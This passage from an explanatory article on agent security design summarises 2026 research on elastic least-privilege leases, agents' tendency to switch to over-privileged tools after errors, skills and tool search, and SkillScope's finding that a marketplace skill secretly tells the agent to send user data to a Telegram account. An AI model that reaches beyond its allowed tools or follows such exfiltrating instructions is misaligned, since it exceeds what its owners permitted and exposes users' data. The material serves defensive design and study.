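An agent may also discover halfway through a task that it needs another permission. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a way to grant it temporarily. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. Holding it uses up a budget that refills slowly, and if the budget runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline. The budget falls at the following rate, before any refill:

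ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful one extra permission is. The proposal's suggested values are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests, so a burst of requests is soon heavily penalised. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination.

The main forbidden combination comes from a rule Meta published in 2025. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three things: input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. s is 1.5 with one of these and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget remains.

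Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Holding permission to read the program's code then uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, and holding both read and write permission uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agent can see these rates, so it has a reason to diagnose the bug before it requests write access. In the proposal's worked example, an agent that does this and gives up both permissions when it finishes uses 93 units, while holding both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

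The three properties stay with a session after the permission that introduced them has expired, because the text the agent has read is still in its context. Under this rule, the system would refuse the refund in Design C once the agent had read the customer's email and the order record. The email is untrusted input, the order record contains a home address, and a refund changes something.

A new session wouldn't solve the problem if the agent read the same email again. Parkinson and colleagues say that such work needs either an exception approved by the owner or a trusted handoff that gives a separate session sanitised input. For the shop, that input would be a checked ticket. So even a proposal for making one agent's permissions flexible needs a boundary when the job combines all three properties.

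The proposal is untested. Its numbers are illustrative, and the worked example comes from a short simulation. It also requires that every tool is labelled correctly and that every route to a resource passes through the component that issues the credentials.

### Why agents choose the more powerful tool

To explain why agents should see these prices, the proposal cites *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which found that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. In each scenario of its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, the agent has three tools with limited powers and three with broader powers, and any of the six can complete the task. The limited tools return temporary errors to test how the agent reacts. A case counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a broader tool before it has tried all the limited ones.

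The figure therefore mostly describes what agents do when something fails. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after one limited tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Across models, the rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

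*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Without labels, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, which confirms that failures cause most of the problem.

With errors switched on, the labels cut the over-privileged cases for Qwen3.5-397B from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of this improvement came from the agent only delaying its use of a powerful tool. It tried each limited tool once, saw three errors and then used a powerful one, although retrying any limited tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer limited tools and retry them helped more. Together, the labels and the instruction raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8%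 to 51.1%, the largest improvement among the eight models.

Labels and instructions are easy to add, but they leave the choice to the agent. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that they can't replace enforcement. For the shop, enforcement means keeping a second, unlimited refund tool out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't switch to it when the normal tool has a temporary error. Both the single-agent design and the split design can do this.

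### Skills and tool search

Builders also create specialised agents to avoid overloading one agent with instructions and tools. An alternative is to give the agent skills, which are packages containing a short description, a set of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent first sees only the descriptions. When a task matches one, it loads that skill's instructions and runs any scripts it needs. The shop could give a single agent one skill for refunds and one for late deliveries, instead of building a separate agent for each.

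In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) converted three small multi-agent systems into single agents with skills. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini. The single agents used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half as long, and their accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points. Both versions scored perfectly on the programming test, but it only checked whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked.

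The conversion works only if the agents can work in sequence, run on the same model and share their whole history. Li says that systems whose agents hold private information can't be converted. Design B is one such system, because its security depends on the refund component not seeing the email.

A single agent also has to find the right skill. In Li's experiments with GPT-4o models, accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills but fell to about 20% with 200. Similar descriptions caused more errors than the number of skills alone, and sorting the skills into categories helped. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they rarely chose the wrong skill. As the library grew, nearly all the additional losses came from runs in which the agent used no skill.

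With tool search, a single agent starts with only a search function and loads the three to five tools that a request needs. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the tool definitions for several common services can otherwise take up about 55,000 tokens before any work starts, and Claude gets much worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 without tool search was more accurate than Opus 4 with it, so the need for tool search may shrink as models improve.

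Anthropic suggests trying tool search before building specialised agents, and starting to consider either at 15 to 20 tools. The refund service has about five, so it doesn't need to split its agent just to make tool selection easier.

Agents still have trouble finding the right skills in large libraries. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents loaded only 53.3% of the relevant skills when the library also contained 100 irrelevant ones. Having a language model choose a shortlist first raised this to 73.0%, but the share of tasks solved within three attempts rose only from 49.4% to 54.9%. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, a hybrid shortlisting method reached 55.2% of the relevant skills. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini became worse at recommending skills once the library reached 50,000.

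A separate model that shortlists skills for an agent is itself a specialised component. According to *The Router Within* (2026), this keeps the agent's context short but leaves the choice to a model that understands the task less well than the agent does. A builder who replaces ten specialised agents with one agent and a skill selector has fewer handoffs, but the selector can still send the agent the wrong instructions.

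### When a skill does more than the task needs

A skill separates instructions but not permissions. Unless the harness restricts it, a skill for writing polite replies can use everything the agent can, including payments.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) examined skills from public marketplaces for actions that the user's request didn't authorise or the task didn't need. One skill, called "deep-work", records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer and the commands they have typed. A user who asks for last week's chart might never notice that this information was sent.

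The SkillScope tool first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and flags any that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates realistic requests and runs the skill with and without each flagged action. If the request doesn't authorise the action, or the task still succeeds without it, SkillScope counts the action as over-privileged. The same action can be acceptable for one request and excessive for another. For example, sending a report to an outside address is fine if the user asked for that.

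SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills, or nearly 10%, though some of these findings may be false alarms. On 200 skills that people had labelled, it had an F1 score of 94.53% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). Half of those skills were over-privileged, but most skills in the marketplaces are probably clean. If the tool wrongly flagged even 5% of 60,000 clean skills, 3,000 of its findings would be false alarms.

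SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that a suspicious action runs only when the request calls for it. After this rewriting, 88.56% fewer over-privileged actions ran, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the test. More than a tenth of the over-privileged actions still ran, so the shop would need its gate even after rewriting a skill this way.

In Design C, the gate would stop a reply skill from sending an order record to an outside address, because the reply stage allows only one message to the confirmed sender. The same limit would have to apply to the skill's scripts, so the shop would need to run them in a sandbox whose only network connection is through the gate.
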